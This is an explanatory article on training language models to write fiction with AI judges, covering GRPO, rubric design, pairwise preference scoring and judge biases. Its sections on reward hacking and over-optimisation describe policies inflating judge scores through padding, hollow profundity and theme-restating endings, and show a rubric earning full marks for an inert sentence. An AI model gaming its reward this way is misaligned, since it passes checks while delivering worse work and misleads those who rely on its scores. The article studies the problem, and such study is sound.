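# Scoring open-ended writing quality for reinforcement learning from AI feedback

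## Why writing has no answer key and how AI feedback replaces one

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one language model, called the judge, grades the outputs of another, called the policy. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce the kind of output that the judge grades highly. The method is useful mainly where no mechanical check can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as in creative writing.

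If a prompt asks for 17 times 24, a program can check the response by looking for 408, but a short story has no such answer to look for. A reward based on a mechanical check is called a verifiable reward. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training models on competition mathematics. Its correctness reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and −1 if it doesn't. Because a program can misread answers written as fractions, roots or formulas, the developers rewrote the problems so that every answer was a whole number. For code, the equivalent check is a set of software tests.

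A request for a thousand-word story about a lighthouse keeper has no reference story to match, and a draft can differ from every good story ever written and still be good. A program can check the word count, the spelling and whether a lighthouse appears, but these checks reveal very little about the story's quality. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call such tasks "fuzzy" and trained a small model on a nearly identical one, using 500 prompts that each suggested a topic in one to five words. In place of a human expert, they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote an assessment of each story and then gave it a score out of 100. When it graded the same story repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, and there is no fact that could show which score was right.

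The usual reason for expecting a judge to help is that judging is easier than writing. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested this on short fiction in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. A small open model wrote several stories for one prompt, compared every pair and picked a winner. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, then compared the chosen story with other stories for the same prompt. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when the small model had only two to pick from, and their win rate grew with the number of candidates. This suggests that a model can pick out better work than it produces on an average attempt. But because GPT-5.2 decided which stories were better, the experiment shows only that the two models agree about stories, not that either is right.

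*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) says that without a checkable answer, the question is whose taste the judge applies. Sometimes a judge's choices match nobody's taste. When asked which text was more creative, one judge in the study, a version of the open model Zephyr, chose a story with its words in scrambled order over the original 87% of the time.

### The training loop

Training repeats a short cycle, often for hundreds of steps.

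1. The training program picks a prompt, such as the request for a lighthouse story.
2. The policy writes several drafts. They differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random.
3. The judge reads the drafts and returns a score for each.
4. The program adjusts the policy's internal weights so that drafts like the better ones become more probable and drafts like the worse ones less so.

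The basic version updates the policy using only the judge's score, even if the judge also wrote a page of reasons.

Step 4 needs some standard for "better". Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, takes the standard from the drafts themselves. The older method, PPO, trains a further network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of the drafts for the same prompt. Each draft then gets an advantage:

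advantage = (draft's score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four drafts score 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7, so the deviations are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Their squares average 0.5, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.71. The advantages are therefore −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update pushes down the probability of the first draft and pushes up that of the fourth, while the two middle drafts contribute nothing. (Some software divides the squares by three instead of four, which gives advantages of ±1.22; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.)

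Every token in a draft receives the same advantage, so training pushes the probabilities of a strong opening and a weak ending in the same direction. Real runs use larger groups, with 64 outputs per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DAPO*. They also limit how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and many penalize drift from the starting model.

The policy learns only from score differences within the group. Scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 would produce the same advantages as 6, 7, 7 and 8. If a judge gives every draft an 8, the policy learns nothing, because each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *DAPO* encountered this problem in mathematics once its policy began to solve some problems on every attempt, and it now discards groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that an AI judge's score adds no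 ranking to a group if it is constant within that group.

AI judges often give different answers the same or similar scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers from 0 to 100, yet 59.8% of 7,000 pairs tied. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) plots judges' scores for research-level mathematics on a scale of 1 to 10, and the scores from two Qwen models cluster near the top. This is one reason to ask a judge which of two drafts is better instead of having it grade each alone.

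Near-ties cause a different problem. If four drafts score 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1, the last draft's advantage is 1.73, more than the 1.41 that a draft one full point above the mean received in the first example. Dividing by the standard deviation has magnified a tenth of a point that may be pure noise. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this over-weighting of groups with little spread and proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. Motwani and colleagues use Dr. GRPO for their fiction runs. In their experiments with prompted judges, Ye and Benton reduced the noise itself by grading each story six times and averaging the scores.

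Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model (a judge trained on preference data, which outputs a number) can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives similar scores to the drafts the policy is likely to write. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows as the inverse cube root of the variance in those scores. Some of the proofs assume a much simplified policy, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the results. The variance depends on the drafts as well as the judge, so a judge that gives one policy's stories clearly different scores may give another's nearly identical ones.

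### From human raters to AI judges

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the earlier approach, raters compare pairs of outputs, engineers train a reward model on the comparisons, and the policy trains against the reward model. This typically takes tens of thousands of human labels.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of those human labels with AI labels. The Anthropic team wrote about ten principles in ordinary language, had a model answer multiple-choice questions about which of two responses better fitted a principle, and trained a preference model on the answers. They called the procedure RLAIF. The AI labels covered only harmlessness, and people still supplied the helpfulness labels. The team wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, and a short written principle can specify much of that, but it is much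 less obvious that one can determine whether a story is good.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested the open question of whether AI labels were as good as human ones. They trained one policy on each kind of label and asked people to rank the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy to a baseline trained on neither kind 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and evaluators preferred the two policies about equally when comparing them directly. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

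That is good evidence for AI feedback on those tasks, and I would not stretch it further.

Unlike a story, a summary has a source text to be faithful to. Both trained policies also wrote longer text than the baseline, which may have swayed the evaluators, but both still outperformed it after a correction for length.

In the same paper, Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. A reward model learns from the starting policy's outputs and becomes less reliable as the policy changes. They instead prompted an off-the-shelf model during training to rate each output from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the score would be 7.4 rather than a whole number. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time.

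Prompted judges and rubrics (written lists of criteria) now often replace the reward model. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, queries a frontier model with a detailed rubric at every GRPO step and trains no reward model. For hard-to-verify tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, which reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. The policy itself is the judge, and training improves its judging along with its answers. Rules and test cases still score easily checked tasks.

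*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing data include expressiveness and creativity. Developers only partly document these practices, so it is hard to know how much they influence the models' fiction. Specially trained judges are also still in use. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) presents a generative reward model for storytelling, and Ye and Benton got better stories by fine-tuning their judge than by rewriting its prompt.

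### When the score and the writing part ways

Reward hacking means raising the reward without raising the quality it is meant to measure. It requires no intent to cheat. If drafts with some habit score slightly higher, each training update makes that habit more common.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists habits that its method penalized while a model trained on creative writing. By step 10, the model was writing dialogue that sounded profound but contradicted itself from one line to the next. By step 25, its stories were running well past 2,000 words, with extra scenes and epilogues that the premise didn't need. A penalty added at step 50 targeted endings that restated the story's themes for several paragraphs after the story had resolved. All of these habits resemble features of good stories, which is presumably why they scored well.

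Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They show that, across all possible policies, two genuinely different reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. A judge that gives every draft an 8 is therefore unhackable but useless. The theorem concerns what could happen across all possible policies, so it doesn't predict that a given training run will go wrong.

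Over-optimisation is the stage at which the training judge's score still rises while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it by using one large reward model in place of human opinion and training policies against smaller models that imitated it. The large model's score rose at first and later declined. Ye and Benton saw the same pattern in short stories within a few hundred steps. An imperfect judge can therefore improve a policy for a while, but it is difficult to know when to stop training.

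Motwani and colleagues saw something milder under a fixed rubric, where the training reward climbed almost to its ceiling but the win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. It is hard to tell from a rising training score whether the writing is improving, standing still or getting worse. Someone has to check the score against judgements that play no part in the reward, either from human readers or from a reference judge (a stronger model or a panel of models).

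### What could show that a score tracks good writing

Experiments with readers give the most direct evidence, but they are slow and readers disagree. Tests on fixed texts are faster. Researchers give a judge pairs of texts that people have already compared and count how often it agrees with them. Studies of length test whether a score rewards length itself. A controlled training run puts the judge under the optimization pressure it will face in use, and a reference judge or readers then check the result. Finished writing models show what a whole training recipe can achieve, but it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the judge.

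These kinds of evidence can disagree. Razin and colleagues' proof implies that a judge can be perfectly accurate on fixed pairs and still train a model poorly. Ye and Benton found that when their training judge's scores correlated with the expert model's, training on the judge's scores raised the scores the expert model gave "sometimes but not always". A reference judge may also miss the same flaws as the training judge, so a run can score well with both and still disappoint readers. In Motwani and colleagues' final test of their own method, however, the model judge and human readers gave similar results. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 73.9% of the time, and human readers preferred them 70.5% of the time.

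## Turning writing quality into a rubric

Anyone who wants a model to write "a moving story" has to tell the judge what to look for. Motwani and colleagues broke story quality into 13 criteria, each worded as a few questions. The closest to "moving" is Emotional Resonance, which starts with "Does the story evoke a genuine emotional response?" and then covers whether the emotion grows out of the narrative or feels forced. These questions narrow the task a little, but the judge still has to decide what counts as genuine. The Show, Don't Tell criterion is easier to apply because a reader can point to imagery, sensory detail and action used in place of stated feelings.

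A criterion that checks for sensory detail can miss the aim, since a story can be full of such detail and still move no one. Judges apply a criterion more consistently when it is easier to see on the page, but meeting such a criterion guarantees less about the quality of the writing. This tradeoff is much of what makes a rubric hard to write.

### Ways to write the criteria

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) borrows a distinction from educational assessment between holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgement, and analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately. Holistic scoring is faster but less informative.

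Ye and Benton's expert judge scores writing holistically. Its prompt contains almost no description of good prose, so the judge has to use its own standards. The prompt also specifies that even a difference of one or two points out of 100 should be meaningful, but the judge's scores for the same story typically varied by more than that.

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) measures creativity in short fiction with 14 yes/no tests, developed from the proposals of eight people with backgrounds in creative writing, including published novelists and university teachers. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories, giving a reason with each answer. They agreed only moderately on individual tests (a Fleiss kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), but more strongly on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69).

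An anchored scale, which describes what each level looks like, falls between a bare number and a yes/no test. The story-judging prompt in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) defines four criteria at four levels, from Novice to Exceptional, and ties the levels to a score from 1 to 100. A story that is mostly at the third level should score between 51 and 75. The anchors stop a judge from giving ordinary work a 90, but the judge can still choose any of the 25 scores within a band.

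A rubric's format may matter less than its content. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gave judges the same six hand-written checks in three forms: a yes/no list, a paragraph to apply as a whole, and a set of 1-to-5 scores. The judges passed 95.8%, 97.9% and 95.8% of the correct reports respectively, and caught every flawed one in all three forms. Without criteria, one judge passed every report that omitted a finding, because nothing in the prompt mentioned completeness. These were factual reports, and whether a finding is missing is a matter of fact. A paragraph about narrative voice might lose more meaning when converted to a list or scores.

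Some rubrics also require evidence. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, fix a rubric once for a whole task, so that the judge cannot reinterpret it from text to text. For each item the judge decides whether the feature is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites the passage that supports the decision. Where possible, a program then checks the citation against the text. On student essays, with GPT-4o as the judge, the method's agreement with human scores was 0.71, against 0.44 for a single holistic score. (The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes large misses more than small ones.)

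That comparison favors the method, because only it had 200 human-scored essays to adjust its scale. Hong and colleagues also gave the rival methods the same adjustment and concluded that it did not explain the whole gain. *POLARIS* likewise has its judge return textual evidence with its scores for long stories. A quotation can show that a storm appears in the story, but it is much weaker evidence that the ending feels earned, because that depends on everything before the ending.

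### General and prompt-specific rubrics

A general rubric applies the same criteria to every story. A prompt-specific rubric for a story about a lighthouse keeper might require that the light fail at some point and that the failure matter.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics written for each question with a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise. On medical and scientific questions, training with the general criteria produced a worse model. The researchers attribute this to general criteria missing what a particular question requires and the usual ways of getting it wrong.

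Motwani and colleagues found something different on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Their 13 general criteria raised the model's score by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for the prompt-specific rubrics. But their method also compared answers in pairs and introduced the criteria one at a time. Without the pairwise comparisons, the gain was 13.4%, so the general criteria roughly matched the specific ones when introduced one at a time. Neither paper made this comparison for fiction. Motwani and colleagues' story rubric is general, with one criterion, Prompt Alignment, covering the requirements in each prompt.

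### Penalties for faults

If every criterion describes something to include, the policy can raise its score only by including more. Penalties give it an incentive to leave things out. The comparison prompt for Creative Writing Bench v3, a fiction benchmark that Motwani and colleagues used, has the judge decide which writer better avoids clichés, "flowery verbosity" and gratuitous metaphor. Penalties are useful even when answers can be checked. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that deduct points for spurious reasoning steps even if the final answer is correct.

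Some faults appear only across many drafts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, whose method adds penalties during training, points out that opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless but opening most replies that way is not. Ending a story at dawn is similar, and a judge that reads one story at a time cannot detect that the last forty also ended there.

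### From verdicts to a reward

Training needs a single number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula, although all the weights in their own data were positive. Good features have positive weights and faults have negative ones, and the judge answers yes or no to each:

reward = (weights of good criteria met + absolute weights of faults avoided) / sum of all absolute weights

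The result is always between 0 and 1. Here is an invented rubric for the lighthouse story, with the verdicts on two versions of a draft.

| Criterion | Weight | Original draft | Draft with one added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper's final choice follows from what the story has shown of her | +4 | Met | Met |
| The reader learns what the keeper has lost | +3 | Not met | Met |
| The keeper and her visitor speak in distinct voices | +2 | Met | Met |
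| The ending explains the theme | −3 | Avoided | Avoided |
| Reward | | (4 + 2 + 3) / 12 = 0.75 | (4 + 3 + 2 + 3) / 12 = 1.0 |

The added sentence is "She had lost a brother to the sea, years ago." It doesn't improve the story, because nobody mentions the brother again or acts differently because of him. But it does tell the reader what the keeper lost, so a judge that answers yes has applied the criterion correctly, and the story now gets a perfect reward.

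If the other drafts in the padded draft's GRPO group all score 0.75, the update makes the whole padded draft more probable, including the unnecessary sentence about the brother.

A stricter criterion, such as "The keeper's loss changes what she does," would help. But the judge then has to decide whether the loss caused her actions, and it may give credit for a loose connection. Mahmoud and colleagues found that weak judges often gave credit for criteria that a draft had only partly met.

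Oddly, the formula also gives a blank page 3/12, or 0.25, for avoiding the fault. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source system for scoring with rubrics, uses a different version. It subtracts the weights of faults committed from the weights of good criteria met, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The original draft then scores 6/9, or 0.67, and the blank page scores 0.

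The choice of formula usually makes no difference for GRPO, because both formulas give the drafts in a group the same order and relative spacing, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. The exception is when negative scores are raised to 0. A draft that meets only the +2 criterion and commits the fault scores −1/9, which becomes 0. A draft that commits the fault and meets no criteria also gets 0, so the policy can't learn from the difference between them.

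The weights are often guesses. Gunjal and colleagues had a model label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, then set the labels' weights by hand to 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

### Who writes the rubric

Experts are the obvious choice to write rubrics, but they are expensive if every prompt needs its own. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a strong model could replace them. On a held-out part of HealthBench, a policy trained with physician-written rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9%. A policy trained on 1-to-10 grades without a rubric scored 23.9%.

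However, the rubric-writing model saw a reference answer for each question, and when it didn't, the trained policy's score fell to 32.0%. A story prompt has no reference answer. Showing the model an admired story instead might produce criteria that describe that story and penalize good drafts that do something else.

A model can also learn to write rubrics from preference data, meaning pairs of responses with a label for the better one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, call their version Rubric-ARM. It trains a rubric writer and a judge together, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter open model:

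1. Both models first imitate example rubrics and example judgements.
2. With the rubric writer frozen, the judge reads a prompt, two responses and a rubric. It earns a reward for picking the response that the label favours, and a further reward for addressing every criterion.
3. With the judge frozen, the rubric writer earns a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the right response, and 0 otherwise.
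4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat on fresh data.

Rubric-ARM alternates between training a rubric writer and a judge, freezing one so that the other has a stable target. Each round trains the judge first, and reversing that order lowered the average benchmark score from 74.8 to 72.4. In one test case, a user asked whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM's first criterion required the response to address thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly, while a rival judge preferred an answer about armed conflict.

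The results on writing are more modest. Rubric-ARM scored 63.2 on WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether judges share people's preferences between pieces of writing, compared with 60.3 for Rubric-RM, an earlier system with no reinforcement learning. When Xu and colleagues trained a policy on Rubric-ARM's verdicts, its score on Creative Writing Bench v3 rose from 37.4 to 39.3. The rubric writer's reward also depends on whether the verdict was right, whatever the reason. If people in the data tended to prefer longer stories, the rubric writer could earn full reward with a criterion such as "develops each scene fully" that in practice measures length.

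### When generated rubrics hurt

A rubric can make a judge less accurate. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o picked the better of two responses on JudgeBench 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with a rubric it had written from the prompt alone. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so this provides little direct evidence about fiction, but accuracy also fell, from 67.1% to 55.2%, on a broad collection of human preferences between chatbot answers.

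Showing the model sample responses before it wrote the rubric raised JudgeBench accuracy to 66.8%, but the judge still did slightly worse on the human preferences than it did with no rubric.

Shen and colleagues attribute the damage to criteria that are too broad, favor worse responses or repeat one another. In their remedy, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), a model first reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes criteria. If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. Splitting also suits GRPO, because a criterion that every draft meets cannot distinguish between them.

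One filter then discards any criterion that favours a response from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o, and another discards criteria that largely repeat those already accepted. The process stops once the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals, by which point the average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to about 20.

The last step sets the weights. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of a wrong verdict:

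P(wrong) ≤ exp(−Δ² / 2V)

Here Δ measures how strongly the weighted criteria together favour the better response, and V is the variance of their combined errors. Ten equally strong criteria with independent errors make Δ²/V ten times as large as one criterion would, but ten copies of the same criterion leave it unchanged because their errors are identical. RRD therefore estimates how much criteria overlap and gives overlapping ones less weight. With these weights, GPT-4o reached 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on the human preferences. Equal weights gave 70.0% and 71.2%, so most of the improvement came from better criteria.

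Overlapping criteria are easy to find in story rubrics. In Motwani and colleagues' list, "Show, Don't Tell" and "Atmosphere & Sensory Detail" both reward sensory detail, so a heavily descriptive draft can earn points under both.

RRD's first filter is harder to defend for fiction because it assumes that the stronger model's response is better in whatever respect the criterion measures. If the stronger model writes more ornate prose, the filter would throw out a criterion that rewards plainness. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) also notes that RRD takes a lot of work to build a rubric for each prompt before any scoring begins. That paper's reproduction of RRD reached 57.63% accuracy on another test, RubricBench.

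The harm from rubrics seems to depend on the task. Xu and colleagues had one commercial model write rubrics and another apply them. The rubrics raised the second model's average accuracy across their tests from 64.9% without rubrics to 71.3% with them, but lowered its accuracy on one set of ordinary chat questions from 89.6% to 79.6%.

### Making scores repeatable

Autorubric combines the usual precautions against erratic scoring. It calls the judge separately for each criterion, so that a good impression of the dialogue cannot affect the verdict on the plot. It shuffles the order of the answer options, requires a short explanation with every verdict, and lets the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion. Users can add worked examples or take a vote among several judges.

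Rao and Callison-Burch tested some of these settings on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference grades. The choice of judge mattered far more than any of the settings. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference grade 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. Turning off the shuffling lowered GPT-5.4-nano's rate by 4.3 points and raised Llama's by 4.6. They ran each configuration once, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the results don't support using the same precautions for every judge.

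How often judges agree also depends on the kind of criterion. When two judges graded AI-written research reports, they disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of verdicts about depth or about listing the required items. Most of what people care about in a story looks more like critical analysis than like listing items.

Repeatable scores can also be consistently wrong. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, judges using a machine-generated checklist agreed with one another almost perfectly, but the checklist led each of them to reject at least 95% of the correct reports.

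Rao and Callison-Burch also used Autorubric's scores as a reward in a small training run. The 402 prompts asked the model to follow complicated instructions, not write stories, and each had about seven yes/no criteria written by experts. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the judge was Gemini 3 Flash, and the judging cost about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined.

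On 81 prompts kept out of training, the best checkpoint scored 0.795, up from 0.756, and its responses were 33% shorter. Length showed no trend across the whole run, however, so the shorter responses don't show that rubrics reduce padding. Rao and Callison-Burch chose that checkpoint because it scored highest on the same 81 prompts, which inflates the gain. When a second judge graded fresh responses from the two models, the improvement shrank to 0.023, which could be due to chance.

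### Whether quality is the sum of its parts

Rubrics are useful mostly for practical reasons. People can read a rubric and object to it. If a model's stories keep explaining their own themes, a developer can increase the penalty from −3 to −6 without collecting new preference data. Developers can also see which criteria account for a change in the total score, which a single holistic score would hide. In the Autorubric run, scores improved most on the criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria for content and factual accuracy remained unmet.

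Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, show that a total score can hide differences between criteria. Three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The AI essays averaged 71.79 and the school students' essays 53.44. Correct spelling and suitable register accounted for 44.7% of that gap, and every rater gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. However, the school students' essays averaged higher than those of any of the four models on creativity of content.

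The sample is small, the models are old, and the readers knew that some of the essays came from AI. Still, once a policy trained on such a total spells perfectly, it can gain more points only on criteria like creativity, on which the three readers agreed least.

The deeper objection to this rubric is that no choice of weights would fix it, because the parts of a story depend on one another. A slow opening may weaken one story but create the tension in another. Motwani and colleagues trained several models on a single criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, while overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

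Chakrabarty and colleagues designed their 14 tests to be additive, expecting more creative stories to pass more of them. Their experts agreed more closely on totals than on single tests, which gives this expectation some support. But the stories by professional authors passed 84.7% of the tests on average, and a published story can fail a test without being worse for it. A policy rewarded for the share of tests passed still has an incentive to eliminate all such harmless failures.

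Other ways of combining the verdicts reduce the problem. A fiction benchmark by Lech Mazur, which Motwani and colleagues also used, averages the square roots of the criterion scores and squares the result. A 9 and a 1 then give 4, where a plain average would give 5, so a high score on one criterion makes up for less of a low score on another. Gunjal and colleagues instead showed the judge the whole rubric and had it give one overall grade from 1 to 10, which trained better models than the weighted sum did. At least in medicine and science, the criteria seem to work better as a reminder of what to consider than as separate scores to add up. However, an overall grade can't be traced back to verdicts on individual criteria.

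## Turning writing quality into preference judgements

A developer can show someone two drafts of the lighthouse story and ask which is better, instead of listing criteria. The reader doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct for a slow opening, and nobody has to guess how much weight each criterion should get. But training still requires a number for each draft, so the developer has to convert these judgements into scores.

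### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual method is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each text has a score r, and the probability that a reader prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used this formula to train judges of short stories. They added a layer that outputs a single number to a small language model and trained it on pairs of stories where the preferred one was known. The model scores each story separately, and training minimizes −log P(preferred story beats the other). This loss is 0.13 when the preferred story scores two points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so training mostly corrects the pairs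 that the model gets badly wrong.

The result is a scalar reward model. It scores each draft on its own, so eight drafts take eight calls. But the scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to both scores in a pair leaves the probability unchanged, and both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, so training doesn't ensure that a 6 for a lighthouse story is equivalent to a 6 for a ghost story. This isn't a problem for GRPO, which only compares drafts for the same prompt.

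### Judges that reason before choosing

A scalar reward model outputs a score without an explanation. A generative reward model writes a critique that a developer can read to see why it chose one story over another, but the stated reasons may have little to do with the merits of the stories.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to how developers train such models. In mathematics, a bad argument rarely reaches the right answer. But a judge choosing between two texts can guess and be right half the time, so rewarding a correct verdict also reinforces any poor critique that came before it.

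Their remedy uses human critiques, which were available for 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs. A second model learns from these which points a good critique should cover, and the reward model gets extra reward for covering them, but only when its verdict is right. Without the extra reward, 25.8% of one model's correct verdicts came with critiques that matched at most half of the human critic's core argument, according to GPT-5.5. The extra reward lowered this to 17.1%.

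It is unclear whether models judge fiction better when they reason first. Fein and colleagues' scalar model agreed with readers on 78% of story pairs, as did a model that answered with only the letter A or B. A version that wrote out its reasoning first agreed with them on 72%. The reasoning examples used for training came from GPT-4.1 and may have taught the smaller models to imitate plausible criticism instead of predicting what readers like.

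Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, found the opposite on a different mix of writing. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 57.6% of the time when they trained it on verdicts alone, and 67.3% when they also trained it to give a rationale.

### Win rates inside a training group

A developer can also skip the reward model and have a prompted judge compare the policy's drafts with one another during training. Each draft's reward is then its win rate, meaning the number of other drafts it beats divided by the number it faces. Four drafts with a clear order give these results:

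| Draft | Wins | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Second | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| Third | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| Worst | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the best draft's advantage is 0.5/0.37, or about 1.34.

Comparisons separate drafts that a pointwise judge would all give an 8. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the same group of outputs repeatedly. The scores for a single output varied about as much as the scores of different outputs, so much of the pointwise reward was noise.

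Win rates have a similar problem, because the advantages in the table are the same whether the best draft is far better than the rest or barely better. If all four drafts are equally good, a judge that has to pick winners will pick them arbitrarily, and the update will treat those picks as real differences in quality.

Comparing every pair of drafts also takes a lot of compute. A group of N drafts contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 8 drafts need 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For 16 drafts, this rises to 120 comparisons, or 240 in both orders. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the extra compute in *Tournament-GRPO* while training a model to write research reports. Comparing all pairs of 8 drafts took 28 judge calls per prompt instead of 8, and training took 88.6 hours instead of about 11.5.

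Several methods reduce the number of comparisons:

- Zhang and colleagues first compare every draft with one that the policy wrote by always choosing the most probable token. The results seed a knockout tournament, which brings the total for 8 drafts down to 14. On travel planning, the resulting policy won 32.5% of its test comparisons, against 32.9% for a policy trained on all pairs.
- *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new output with the best, median and worst of those already finished.
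- *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits the group into random pairs and judges each pair in both orders, so 8 drafts need only 8 calls. But a good draft that happens to meet a better one counts as a loser.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on writing tasks. It averaged 80.3 across three writing benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for a model trained on pointwise scores from the same judge. However, AI judges also scored the benchmarks.

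### Order effects and circular verdicts

Each pair is judged twice because of position bias, a judge's tendency to favor whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that swapping the texts changed 25% to 50% of verdicts in earlier studies. They tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no position bias, while Qwen 3 8B chose the text in its favored position about 69% of the time. Qwen also gave nearly identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again in the same order, so repetition alone would not have revealed the bias.

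Newer judges are less affected by the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five language models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. But a good result on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a mild bias in Norman and colleagues' test, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it strongly favored the second text, choosing it in both orders in 794 of the 908 cases that showed an order effect.

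A verdict that changes when the two responses are swapped contains almost no information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on questions with known answers. Their verdicts in the original order were right on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping made no difference, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it did, so it makes sense to count a changed verdict as a tie.

Cheaper judges could make it easier to afford judging each pair in both orders. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without generating text and cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models. All eight were sensitive to order. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone also cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Those answers were about mathematics and science, where emotional tone is irrelevant. In a story, tone is part of the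 work, so it would be especially hard to tell this sensitivity from legitimate judgement.

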